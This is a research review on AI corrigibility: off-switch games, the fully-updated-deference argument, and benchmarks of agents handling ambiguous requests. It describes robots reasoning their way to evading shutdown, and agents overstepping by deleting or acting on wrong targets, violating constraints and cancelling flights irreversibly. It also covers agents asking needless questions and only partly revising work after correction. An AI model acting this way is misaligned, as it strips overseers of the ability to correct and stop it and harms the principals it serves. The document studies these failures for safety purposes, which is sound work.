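Benavoli and colleagues treat not deferring as equivalent to disabling the off switch. In practice these can differ, because an assistant might start deleting files without asking and still leave the off switch working. Disabling the switch might also take some effort. Suppose that doing so lowered the payoff by 1, and that Rob accepts that Alice wants the hotel and values it at 30. Rob would then leave the switch alone as long as Alice was wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time. Making the switch hard to disable is therefore one way to protect people from an agent that has committed to one hypothesis.

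### Putting the stop instruction first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider another reason why people may look unreliable to an agent. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone might find one answer kinder and the other more accurate, and choose differently on different days. The agent would take this inconsistency for error, and if it had no uncertainty about what the person wants, it would then have a reason not to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, and building agents that can represent such preferences.

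They also propose a way to make an agent obey a shutdown instruction whatever it thinks about the task. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough, however large, because if the agent has enough tasks to finish, their combined value will exceed it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every option that earned it would be worth infinity and the agent couldn't choose between them.

Their solution is a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of useful work can outweigh stopping when the principal says "stop". When the principal wants it to continue, every option that does so ranks above shutting down, so the agent has no reason to shut itself down and chooses the option that does the task best.

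Strict priority suits some rules better than others. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues think "shut down when told" is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave for future work how to build such a ranking into a real system.

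If someone did build it, an agent's willingness to stop would no longer depend on its uncertainty about the task. A file assistant that had committed to the deletion hypothesis would halt when told to, even if it was sure the principal was mistaken. But it would still start deleting without asking, so the principal would have to notice in time to stop it.

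## Correction when the true intention is missing from the agent's hypotheses

In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot defers to the human because the true value is among those it considers possible, and the human's decision helps it identify that value. If the true value is missing from its hypotheses, weighing all of them may protect the principal no better than committing to one.

Suppose an assistant is tidying folders one at a time, and its principal can object after each action. The assistant considers two hypotheses, that the principal objects to 10 per cent of its actions or to 30 per cent, and starts with equal credence in each. The true rate is 60 per cent. After 20 actions, the principal has objected to 12. The odds in favour of the 30 per cent hypothesis are now

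$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{8} \approx 71{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The assistant followed Bayes' rule at every step and is almost certain of something false. Suppose an action scores 1 if the principal accepts it and −2 if they object, while doing nothing scores 0. With an objection rate of $r$, an action scores $1 - 3r$ on average, which is 0.7 at a rate of 10 per cent, 0.1 at 30 per cent and −0.8 at the true rate of 60 per cent. The assistant will carry on however many objections it receives, just as a best-hypothesis agent would, because acting has a positive expected score under both of its hypotheses.

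More evidence makes the agent more confident. After 100 actions and 60 objections, the odds in favour of the 30 per cent hypothesis are about $10^{24}$ to 1.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

If the principal objected to 30 per cent of actions, the chance of 12 or more objections in 20 would be only about 0.5 per cent. The assistant can't tell that this hypothesis fits poorly by comparing it with the other one. The probability of exactly 12 objections is about 0.004 under this hypothesis and 0.00000005 under the other. Bayes' rule divides both numbers by their total, so the credences would be the same if both were a million times smaller.

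A check of absolute fit tests how well the leading hypothesis predicts the record, regardless of how well the other hypotheses do. If the assistant asked for help whenever its best hypothesis gave the record a probability below 1 per cent, it would stop and ask here. However, a true hypothesis will occasionally fail the check too, and more often if the assistant repeats it after every action. A failed check also doesn't show which hypothesis is missing.

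*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested a check of this kind in simulation. A person orders a robot to take one of ten actions. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each of ten features of those actions, and can then obey or do something else. Because the person makes mistakes, a full-credence robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

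When a robot's model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Giving an agent too many possibilities is therefore safer than giving it too few.

One of their results favours acting on a single estimate. A robot that chose whichever preferences made the person's orders most probable took the same actions even if it misjudged how error-prone the person was. The full-credence robot lacked this protection. The single-estimate robot also obeyed the person's first order whenever any robot acting on an estimate would have done so. This obedience depended on ignoring its prior credences. A best-hypothesis agent, which uses those credences to pick the most probable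 hypothesis, might disobey a first order that the full-credence robot would follow.

Milli and colleagues based their check on this readiness to obey a first order. The robot obeyed its first ten orders and, for each one, worked out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A robot with a good model should nearly always find that it would have. If this robot didn't, it assumed that its model was wrong and obeyed every later order. The check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

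*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes an error that this check would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, records both as the same action, and always performs the bad one. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. An assistant whose log recorded both archiving and deleting as "removed" could pass the check in the same way.

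### Flawed models of the human

Carey's main example is a sign error in a robot's program. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the person has one set of preferences and −50 if they have another, and the two are equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, a bug makes the robot value the risky action at 54 when it should be −50. The risky action then looks better to the robot under both sets of preferences, so however uncertain it is about which set the person has, it ignores an order to choose the safe action and a later order to shut down. Across all games, the bug causes a loss of 50 in one game in twenty, an average of 2.5 per game, while the most that can be gained in any game is 2.

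If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the person can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and switching the robot off if it heads for the risky one. This stops working once the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch has effect, because it expects to gain by doing so. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, since even a robot without the bug would then prefer shutting down to working. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for what it would lose works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off.

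Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that people can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents Carey's disagreement with Milli and colleagues as being about whether treating shutdown as evidence is a feature or a bug. In the sign-error case it is a bug, because the evidence can't change what the robot does.

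*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers cases where other assumptions of the off-switch game fail. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot concludes that this action is bad, but it stays on and proposes the other next, because that one might be good and 99 rounds remain. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because "shut down" then means that neither action is worth taking.

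Human error is harder to deal with in a long game, since people make more mistakes when judging long plans. Asking about one small step at a time would reduce the mistakes, but if the robot is penalized for each question, it will sometimes act without asking. These failures are fairly mild, because the robots usually pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. Carey's robot fails more seriously, because it does what it was told not to do.

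#### What one-round correction achieves

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their block-building robot corrigible, by which they mean that the person can convey any goal on its list, whatever credences it starts with. This is a narrower property than not resisting correction. A robot that treats each placement as a signal can go from a credence of 0.01 in the right shape to near certainty after a single block.

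The proof requires a finite list of goals that includes the true one, and an almost perfectly rational person. Each goal must also have its own signalling action that does not make the goal harder to achieve. The analysis leaves out moves that make no sense for any listed goal, such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act, which is a safeguard separate from the proof.

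So the method helps when the true hypothesis has a low credence, but not when it is missing. If the person wanted a third shape, and their first block happened to match the signal for one of the two listed shapes, the robot would become almost certain of that shape and build it. The method can also fail when the true shape is listed but the person isn't signalling. For one of the two shapes, the next block can go in either of two places. A person who builds that shape as if alone, and chooses between the places at random, will match the signal for the other shape half the time.

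### Fully updated deference

Even an agent that learns well may have a reason to resist shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has pressed this objection against relying on uncertainty, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out in detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has credences in several accounts of what people want, and no outcome is close to the best under all of them.
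2. It believes that what people do is good evidence of which account is right.
3. It can avoid being shut down and go on observing people.
4. Once it has learned all it can, it expects to achieve the right goal better than people would without it.
5. It can foresee all of this before it has learned anything.

The agent should therefore avoid shutdown now. The first two premises also made deference attractive. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two goals. A compromise scores 5 under either goal, and if the agent is switched off, people acting on their own score 6 under whichever goal is true. If those are the only options, the agent lets them switch it off. But if it could stay on, learn the goal and then score 10, minus 1 for the delay, it would expect 9 and resist shutdown.

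This would do little harm if the agent ended up with the right goal. It becomes dangerous if the agent's final estimate is far from what people want because its designers gave it the wrong set of possibilities. The agent would then resist correction much as one with a fixed, wrong goal would.

Making the agent believe that it can't learn from people doesn't solve the problem, because it would then have no reason to think that people know better, and so no reason to defer to them. If nothing can resolve an agent's uncertainty, it acts on the average of its hypotheses, which also works like a fixed goal.

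The off-switch game excludes all this by giving the robot only one source of information, the human's decision. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that an agent with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source, and only then decide what to do. A file assistant could easily have another source, such as the principal's old messages.

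#### The dispute with Russell

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks their favourite colour, is told red, and makes red paperclips. Alexander also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell about this argument. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where much of the work on assistance games began.

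Russell replied that the AI in this story must have started with a credence of 0 in every goal except paperclips, and that nobody should give an AI such a prior. He added that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission for it unless it is certain that observing is harmless. He also argued that if the closest goal on the AI's list differed from the true one by only 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

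Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would end up anywhere near human values. The agent can also stop deferring before it is certain, once it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting. A perfect learning rule would produce an agent that did the right thing, but if one line of the rule were faulty, people still couldn't correct the agent.

Alexander doesn't take a side, and thinks the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. The objections example shows that this can happen even when the hypotheses are simple and the agent updates honestly. Russell's 0.1 per cent measures lost value, and a small omission from a list of hypotheses can lose much more than that. For example, an assistant might understand everything about its principal's filing habits except that the law requires the principal to keep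 certain contracts, and so delete those contracts.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) calls Russell's approach "open within closed", because the agent is uncertain only within limits that someone has fixed. It also argues that if some human values can't be compared on one scale, there is no true utility function for the agent to find. No list of hypotheses would then contain the truth, so adding more wouldn't help.

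### Whether a surprising order to stop is enough

A common reply is that a good Bayesian agent should never be certain that its list of hypotheses is complete. If the principal does something the agent considered very improbable, such as desperately trying to shut it down, the agent should suspect that a hypothesis is missing.

This works in the objections example if the assistant has a third hypothesis, with a starting credence of 0.01, under which every objection rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After 12 objections in 20 actions, its credence in this hypothesis is about 0.2. Acting at that point has an expected payoff of about −0.07, so the assistant stops. If it had continued and received 24 objections in 40 actions, the credence would have reached about 0.89.

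A single order to stop is weaker evidence, because the agent can attribute it to human error. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that its list contains the truth, and every hypothesis on the list favours continuing. It thinks the principal gives a mistaken order to stop 2 per cent of the time. It reserves the remaining 0.1 per cent for a missing hypothesis on which the principal would certainly tell it to stop. One order raises the probability of the missing hypothesis to about 5 per cent. If mistakes are independent, a second order raises it to 71 per cent and a third to 99 per cent. But if the agent attributes the orders to one lasting misunderstanding, the probability stays at about 5 per cent however many times the principal repeats them.

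So the reply depends on the agent's model of its principal, which may also be wrong. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a contributor to the post imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person begs for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are biased against admitting to plain tastes.

The agent also needs to know what to do once it suspects that the true intention is missing from its hypotheses. In the objections example, the extra hypothesis has known payoffs because the score for each objection is fixed. An agent that suspects only "something I haven't thought of" can't calculate what any action is worth. Its designer could tell it to assume that stopping is safe, but it would then stop because of that instruction.

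A further difficulty, according to Arbital, is that an agent that invents new hypotheses and updates on them will normally trust the result. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its conclusions will still be wrong after it accounts for the correction. This resembles the puzzle of Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses.

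### Making correction independent of the estimate

People's desire for an agent to stop when told is much simpler than the rest of what they want. Paul Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that an agent can predict this desire without an accurate model of the others. In the objections example, the principal could want the agent to stop when told whether the rate is 10, 30 or 60 per cent, so the agent could be confident of this even if the true rate were missing from its list.

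Christiano describes an agent that tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. It might predict how highly the overseer would rate each possible action and choose the highest-rated one. If the overseer presses the off switch, the agent turns off because that is what the overseer wants at that moment, and it doesn't have to infer anything about the value of its task. Ignoring the switch would get a poor rating, however good the results might be.

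Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares people's long-term values and allows correction only as a means to them. A slight difference in values could turn that agent into an adversary. He argues that an agent that wants to be correctable should want its errors fixed, because even a rough picture of its overseer includes the overseer's wish for the agent to understand them better. He calls this a "basin of attraction", meaning that agents that start close enough to correctable should become more so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about engineers finding and fixing problems in successive designs. If that is right, the improvement depends on the engineers as well as on the agent's good intentions.

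Christiano's claim is most convincing when the agent receives a plain order to stop in a familiar situation. He says his argument mostly covers situations like those the agent was trained on, and that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection if the learning fails in other situations.

#### Separate objectives in order of priority

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on predicting what people want. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, his guarantees don't require the agent to be uncertain about preferences at all. The agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

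1. waiting for the human's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The agent adds up its scores on these, multiplied by weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains $2\alpha_1$. If the task payoff always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the agent will wait as long as

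$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

The right-hand side is the most the agent could gain on honesty, caution and the task combined by not waiting. Similar conditions protect the lower-ranked safety objectives. A mistake about the task can't overturn the ranking as long as the task's payoff stays within these limits. If Carey's sign error affected only the task objective, the robot would still propose the risky action, but it would wait and the human could refuse. A sign error in the first objective would be disastrous, so that objective has to be right. It is much smaller than a complete model of what someone wants, and closer to the module that Carey recommends.

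Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the objectives and in planning. In a single round, the chance of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible rises at most in proportion to those errors.

His guarantee for many rounds covers only agents that care very little about the future, which excludes most agents that plan long jobs. Let $\gamma$ be the weight the agent gives to a payoff one round later, compared with one now. The theorem assumes that every safety margin exceeds a bound on what later rounds could be worth. The smallest margin is less than $\alpha_4$ and the bound is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the assumption can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9.

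Obedience does not guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To rule this out in a single round, he assumes that the human, given what they know, refuses every action that looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down at the start does no harm on average. If an assistant waits for approval before every action, its principal has a lot to review and may start approving actions without reading them. Nayebi says his framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models, because developers would first need reliable ways to train each objective.

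## What language-model agents do with ambiguous requests

A language model doesn't work from a table of hypotheses, credences and payoffs like the file assistant's, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it has settled on one reading of a request. They usually give it a request they know is ambiguous and see whether it asks for clarification, hedges or goes ahead.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

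Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the public AmbigQA dataset. Of these questions, 575 have more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. The models were fairly old when the paper appeared in May 2026. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two were Claude models, and two were small Qwen models.

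In one test, Su and Cardie gave each model a definition of ambiguity and asked it to classify questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. Nine of the ten models recognised between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4 recognised only 15 per cent. In another test, the models simply had to answer the same questions. No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and eight asked on fewer than 2 per cent. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often.

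The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is smaller than these figures suggest, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
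| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgements were nearly useless. Claude Sonnet was best at telling the two apart, but it called ambiguous questions ambiguous only 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 62 per cent of the clear questions. Claude Haiku, the model that actually asked most often, asked about clear questions (5.4 per cent) slightly more often than about ambiguous ones.

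#### Whether this is acceptance without belief

Models that classify a question as ambiguous, yet answer it as though it had one reading, may not have considered the other readings until they received the classification prompt. Their behaviour looks much like that of Cohen's lawyer, who argues from a premise she doesn't believe, but she has considered whether her client is guilty. Someone asked who won the World Cup may similarly answer about the men's football tournament because they didn't think of any other, rather than from a policy of ignoring the others, and readily agree afterwards that the question was ambiguous.

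The answers don't show which of the two policies the models resemble. A wrong answer to a factual question does about equal harm whichever reading was right, so a best-hypothesis agent and a full-credence agent would give the same answer. A full-credence agent would also answer directly if it expected no credit for asking. Su and Cardie suspect that training has taught models to expect this, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful, but they did not test this.

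Telling the policies apart requires tasks in which a model can do damage, so that researchers can vary how harmful a mistake would be.

### Traces of a refuted reading

A model that has accepted a reading only provisionally should drop it when the user rejects it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes an upbeat memo. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as though it were written to impress a board.

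In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues presented each of 290 writing, planning and coding tasks in three ways: as a full request, with the clarification before the ambiguous part, and with the ambiguous part first. The models had equivalent information by the end of all three versions, but their success rates differed by version.

| Model | Full request | Clarification first | Ambiguous part first |
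|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Putting the ambiguous part first lowered success by 7.2 points for one model and 9.7 for the other. Early commitment may not explain the whole drop, because both models also did worse with the clarification first than with the full request, although neither case gave them a chance to form the wrong reading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate commitment from other effects of order, such as giving recent messages more weight.

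They therefore looked for more direct evidence, in the form of traces that the rejected reading had left in the final answer. These could be leftover words, ideas or structure. If $\phi(y,z)$ measures how well an output $y$ fits a reading $z$, they define the idea as

$$C = \max\bigl(0,\ \phi(y,z^-) - \phi(y,z^+)\bigr),$$

where $z^-$ is the reading the user rejected and $z^+$ is the one they confirmed. In practice, nobody calculated $\phi$. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the answers and scored them, with 0 meaning no traces. Since it was also one of the two models under test, and Lin and colleagues call for human evaluation in future work, the scores are best treated as rough.

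#### Why coding fared worst

When the ambiguous part came first, the average trace score was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. Lin and colleagues explain that a writer can often fix a wrong assumption by editing a few sentences, whereas a wrong assumption in a program affects its interfaces, its data structures and the order of its steps. A model may agree that a function needs different inputs and still leave the old ones in place. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5 per cent of the time but changed course only 86.4 per cent of the time. In writing tasks, they changed course more often than they acknowledged the correction.

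The coding tasks were also the hardest, with a success rate of 24.4 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for writing. Some of the difference in traces may therefore reflect how well the models could do the tasks.

Models changed course after most corrections in all three kinds of task. They more often failed by revising only part of the work than by refusing to reconsider. A file assistant would be revising only part of its work if it stopped deleting files when its principal objected but left a script set to empty the folder that night.

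#### Summaries and lists of hypotheses

Agents on long jobs often replace the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 62.5 per cent of summaries recorded an open question as settled. Only 5 per cent contained the wrong reading, but an agent has no reason to ask later about a guess recorded as settled. Using summaries raised the success rate from 43.2 to 48.7 per cent, but also raised the average trace score from 0.177 to 0.228. Requiring the model to keep a record of one current interpretation raised the score to 0.295.

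The highest score, 1.029, came from asking the model to list several hypotheses. This is weak evidence against weighing every hypothesis, because the models had no reliable way to discard the ones the user had ruled out. Unlike a model that only lists hypotheses, a full-credence agent lowers its credence in the ruled-out ones by Bayes' rule. Listing five hypotheses instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7 to 19.1 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22.6 to 5.0 per cent.

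#### Starting again after a correction

Lin and colleagues tried telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions after a clarification and rebuild its answer, a method they call rollback. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the average trace score fell from 0.1 to 0.

They also compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request. In the two-phase method, the model first resolves what is unclear, then answers the clarified request.

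| Method | Committed to a wrong reading | Average trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase | 0% | 0 |

Asking first kept the models from committing to a wrong reading, but some traces of that reading remained unless they also wrote the answer from scratch. The supplementary experiments had only 200 trials in total, and Lin and colleagues regard them as evidence about the cause of the problem, not as proof that a better prompt would solve it.

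### How often agents ask, and when

An agent that works for an hour before asking what its principal wants may have to redo most of the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested three models on tasks in a simulated company, with part of the instructions left out. The models could get the missing information by asking a simulated user. Each model did 100 sessions.

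GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the job, and Claude's came 50 per cent of the way through. Some of the jobs could succeed without the missing information, so not asking wasn't always a mistake.

To measure how much timing matters, Gulati and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the agents couldn't ask questions and the researchers supplied the missing information at a fixed point in each job. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short jobs, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, this rate was 78 per cent if the agent learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent at three tenths, and 39 per cent at seven tenths. Agents that never learned the goal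 had a rate of 40 per cent, so learning it at seven tenths didn't help. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late, especially about goals, but their other results are less clear. On code-repair jobs, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for those that never learned it. In the simulated company, where the models had chosen when to ask, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference. Even agents with complete instructions succeeded in only 20 per cent of those cases, so timing had little room to affect the success rate.

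GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but completed only 3 per cent of its sessions successfully, compared with 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking lowered GPT-5.2's success rate.

### Acting on the wrong target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on DevOps work, which means maintaining software and the systems it runs on. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, based on real incidents or the documented behaviour of real tools. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in all 32 versions, and the agents could act without approval.

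Ji and colleagues tested three models in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required.

| Model and harness | Did the right thing and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked a question instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
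| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Every agent overstepped more often than it got the task exactly right. DeepSeek V4 had both the most successes and the most oversteps, because it nearly always acted. Behavior depended on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier to choose.

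Agents made the most errors when the target was vague. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 8.6 per cent of such runs were fully correct and 75.1 per cent affected a wrong target. The agents tended to pick a plausible object from what they could see and act on it, much as an agent committed to one best hypothesis would. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not often enough to prevent these errors.

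#### Whether the stakes change what agents do

The versions that varied the possible damage nearly provide the test that factual questions can't. A full-credence agent that is unsure of its target should act less often when a mistake would affect a shared live system than when it would affect only a contained one. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when little damage was possible and in 64.0 per cent when a lot was possible. The difference was small for all five combinations of model and harness. This is the best evidence in these studies that agents choose the most likely reading without weighing the consequences of being wrong.

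The evidence isn't conclusive. The averages include instructions that named the target exactly, where the prospect of damage is a weaker reason to stop, but these made up only a quarter of the total, so including them is unlikely to have masked a large effect. The agents may also not have understood from the wording how serious a mistake would be, in which case they may have weighed the payoffs but misjudged them.

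Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found something similar with 17 models and a wider range of jobs. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 per cent. On pairs where the change made the requested action ambiguous, GLM-5 did best with 53.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 33.3 per cent.

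The agents were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8 per cent of those that only called for a report. This comparison is between different tasks, so it is less direct than the one by Ji and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also tested tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent continued even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it. Other agents noticed a problem only after taking an irreversible step. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

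### Unclear goals and unclear limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared instructions that were unclear about the goal, the context (the information needed to reach the goal) or the constraints (what the agent must not do along the way). It took 48 tasks and either made one of these parts ambiguous or left it out. The 20,160 runs used two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. These models are newer than those in most of the other studies.

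When an agent asked for clarification, nobody replied. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how the run would have turned out with a reply, using the same agent's average result when it had complete instructions.

| Gap in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
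| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was unclear, the agents usually left the task unfinished, which the principal can see. When the constraints were ambiguous, they finished nearly as often as they did with complete instructions, but violated the constraints in more than half of the runs. A principal who checks only whether the job is done might not notice these violations. Answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by only about 3 points, because they rarely asked about constraints.

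The result for missing constraints is harder to interpret because the agents, which failed every time, were judged by a rule that was no longer in their instructions. The runs with ambiguous constraints are better evidence of how agents handle doubt, because those instructions still gave some sign that a limit existed.

A model's performance with complete instructions was also a poor guide to how it handled these gaps. The two GPT-5.6 models succeeded most often when nothing was missing but came last on average over the six kinds of gap, with success rates of 17.0 and 13.6 per cent. The smaller DeepSeek V4 model came first, with 24.8 per cent. Later models may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect greater ability alone to fix the problem.

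### When asking makes things worse

In November 2026, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues tested telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever a request was ambiguous (*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, 2026). The model talked to a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind. If the model asked a relevant question, the user answered it. If the model answered based on the wrong reading, the user corrected it. The conversation could last up to ten turns.

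On AmbigQA, telling the model to ask clarifying questions cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its accuracy fell from 63.5 to 59.8 per cent and the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. The model asked an average of 1.83 questions per conversation that it had already asked or the user had already settled. For example, after the user narrowed down what they meant, it would often divide the same point into finer distinctions and ask about those.

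Asking lowered accuracy from 66.2 to 61.7 per cent when the task was to write a database query, but raised it slightly, from 69.5 to 70.1 per cent, when the task was to draw a chart. Dutta and colleagues suggest that chart requests leave less to ask about because the data table limits the possible readings.

This is good evidence that a general instruction to ask can backfire. It is weaker evidence that agents should guess, because the simulated user always corrected wrong guesses and those guesses did no damage. The test resembles a file clean-up with a working backup, where there is much less reason to ask first.

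Other studies also found that agents can ask too many questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that received only a prompt to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 156 tasks with clear instructions. Depending on the model, between 2.6 and 17.3 per cent of runs ended with the agent asking a needless question instead of doing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, although it did best in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which also penalised agents for stopping unnecessarily.

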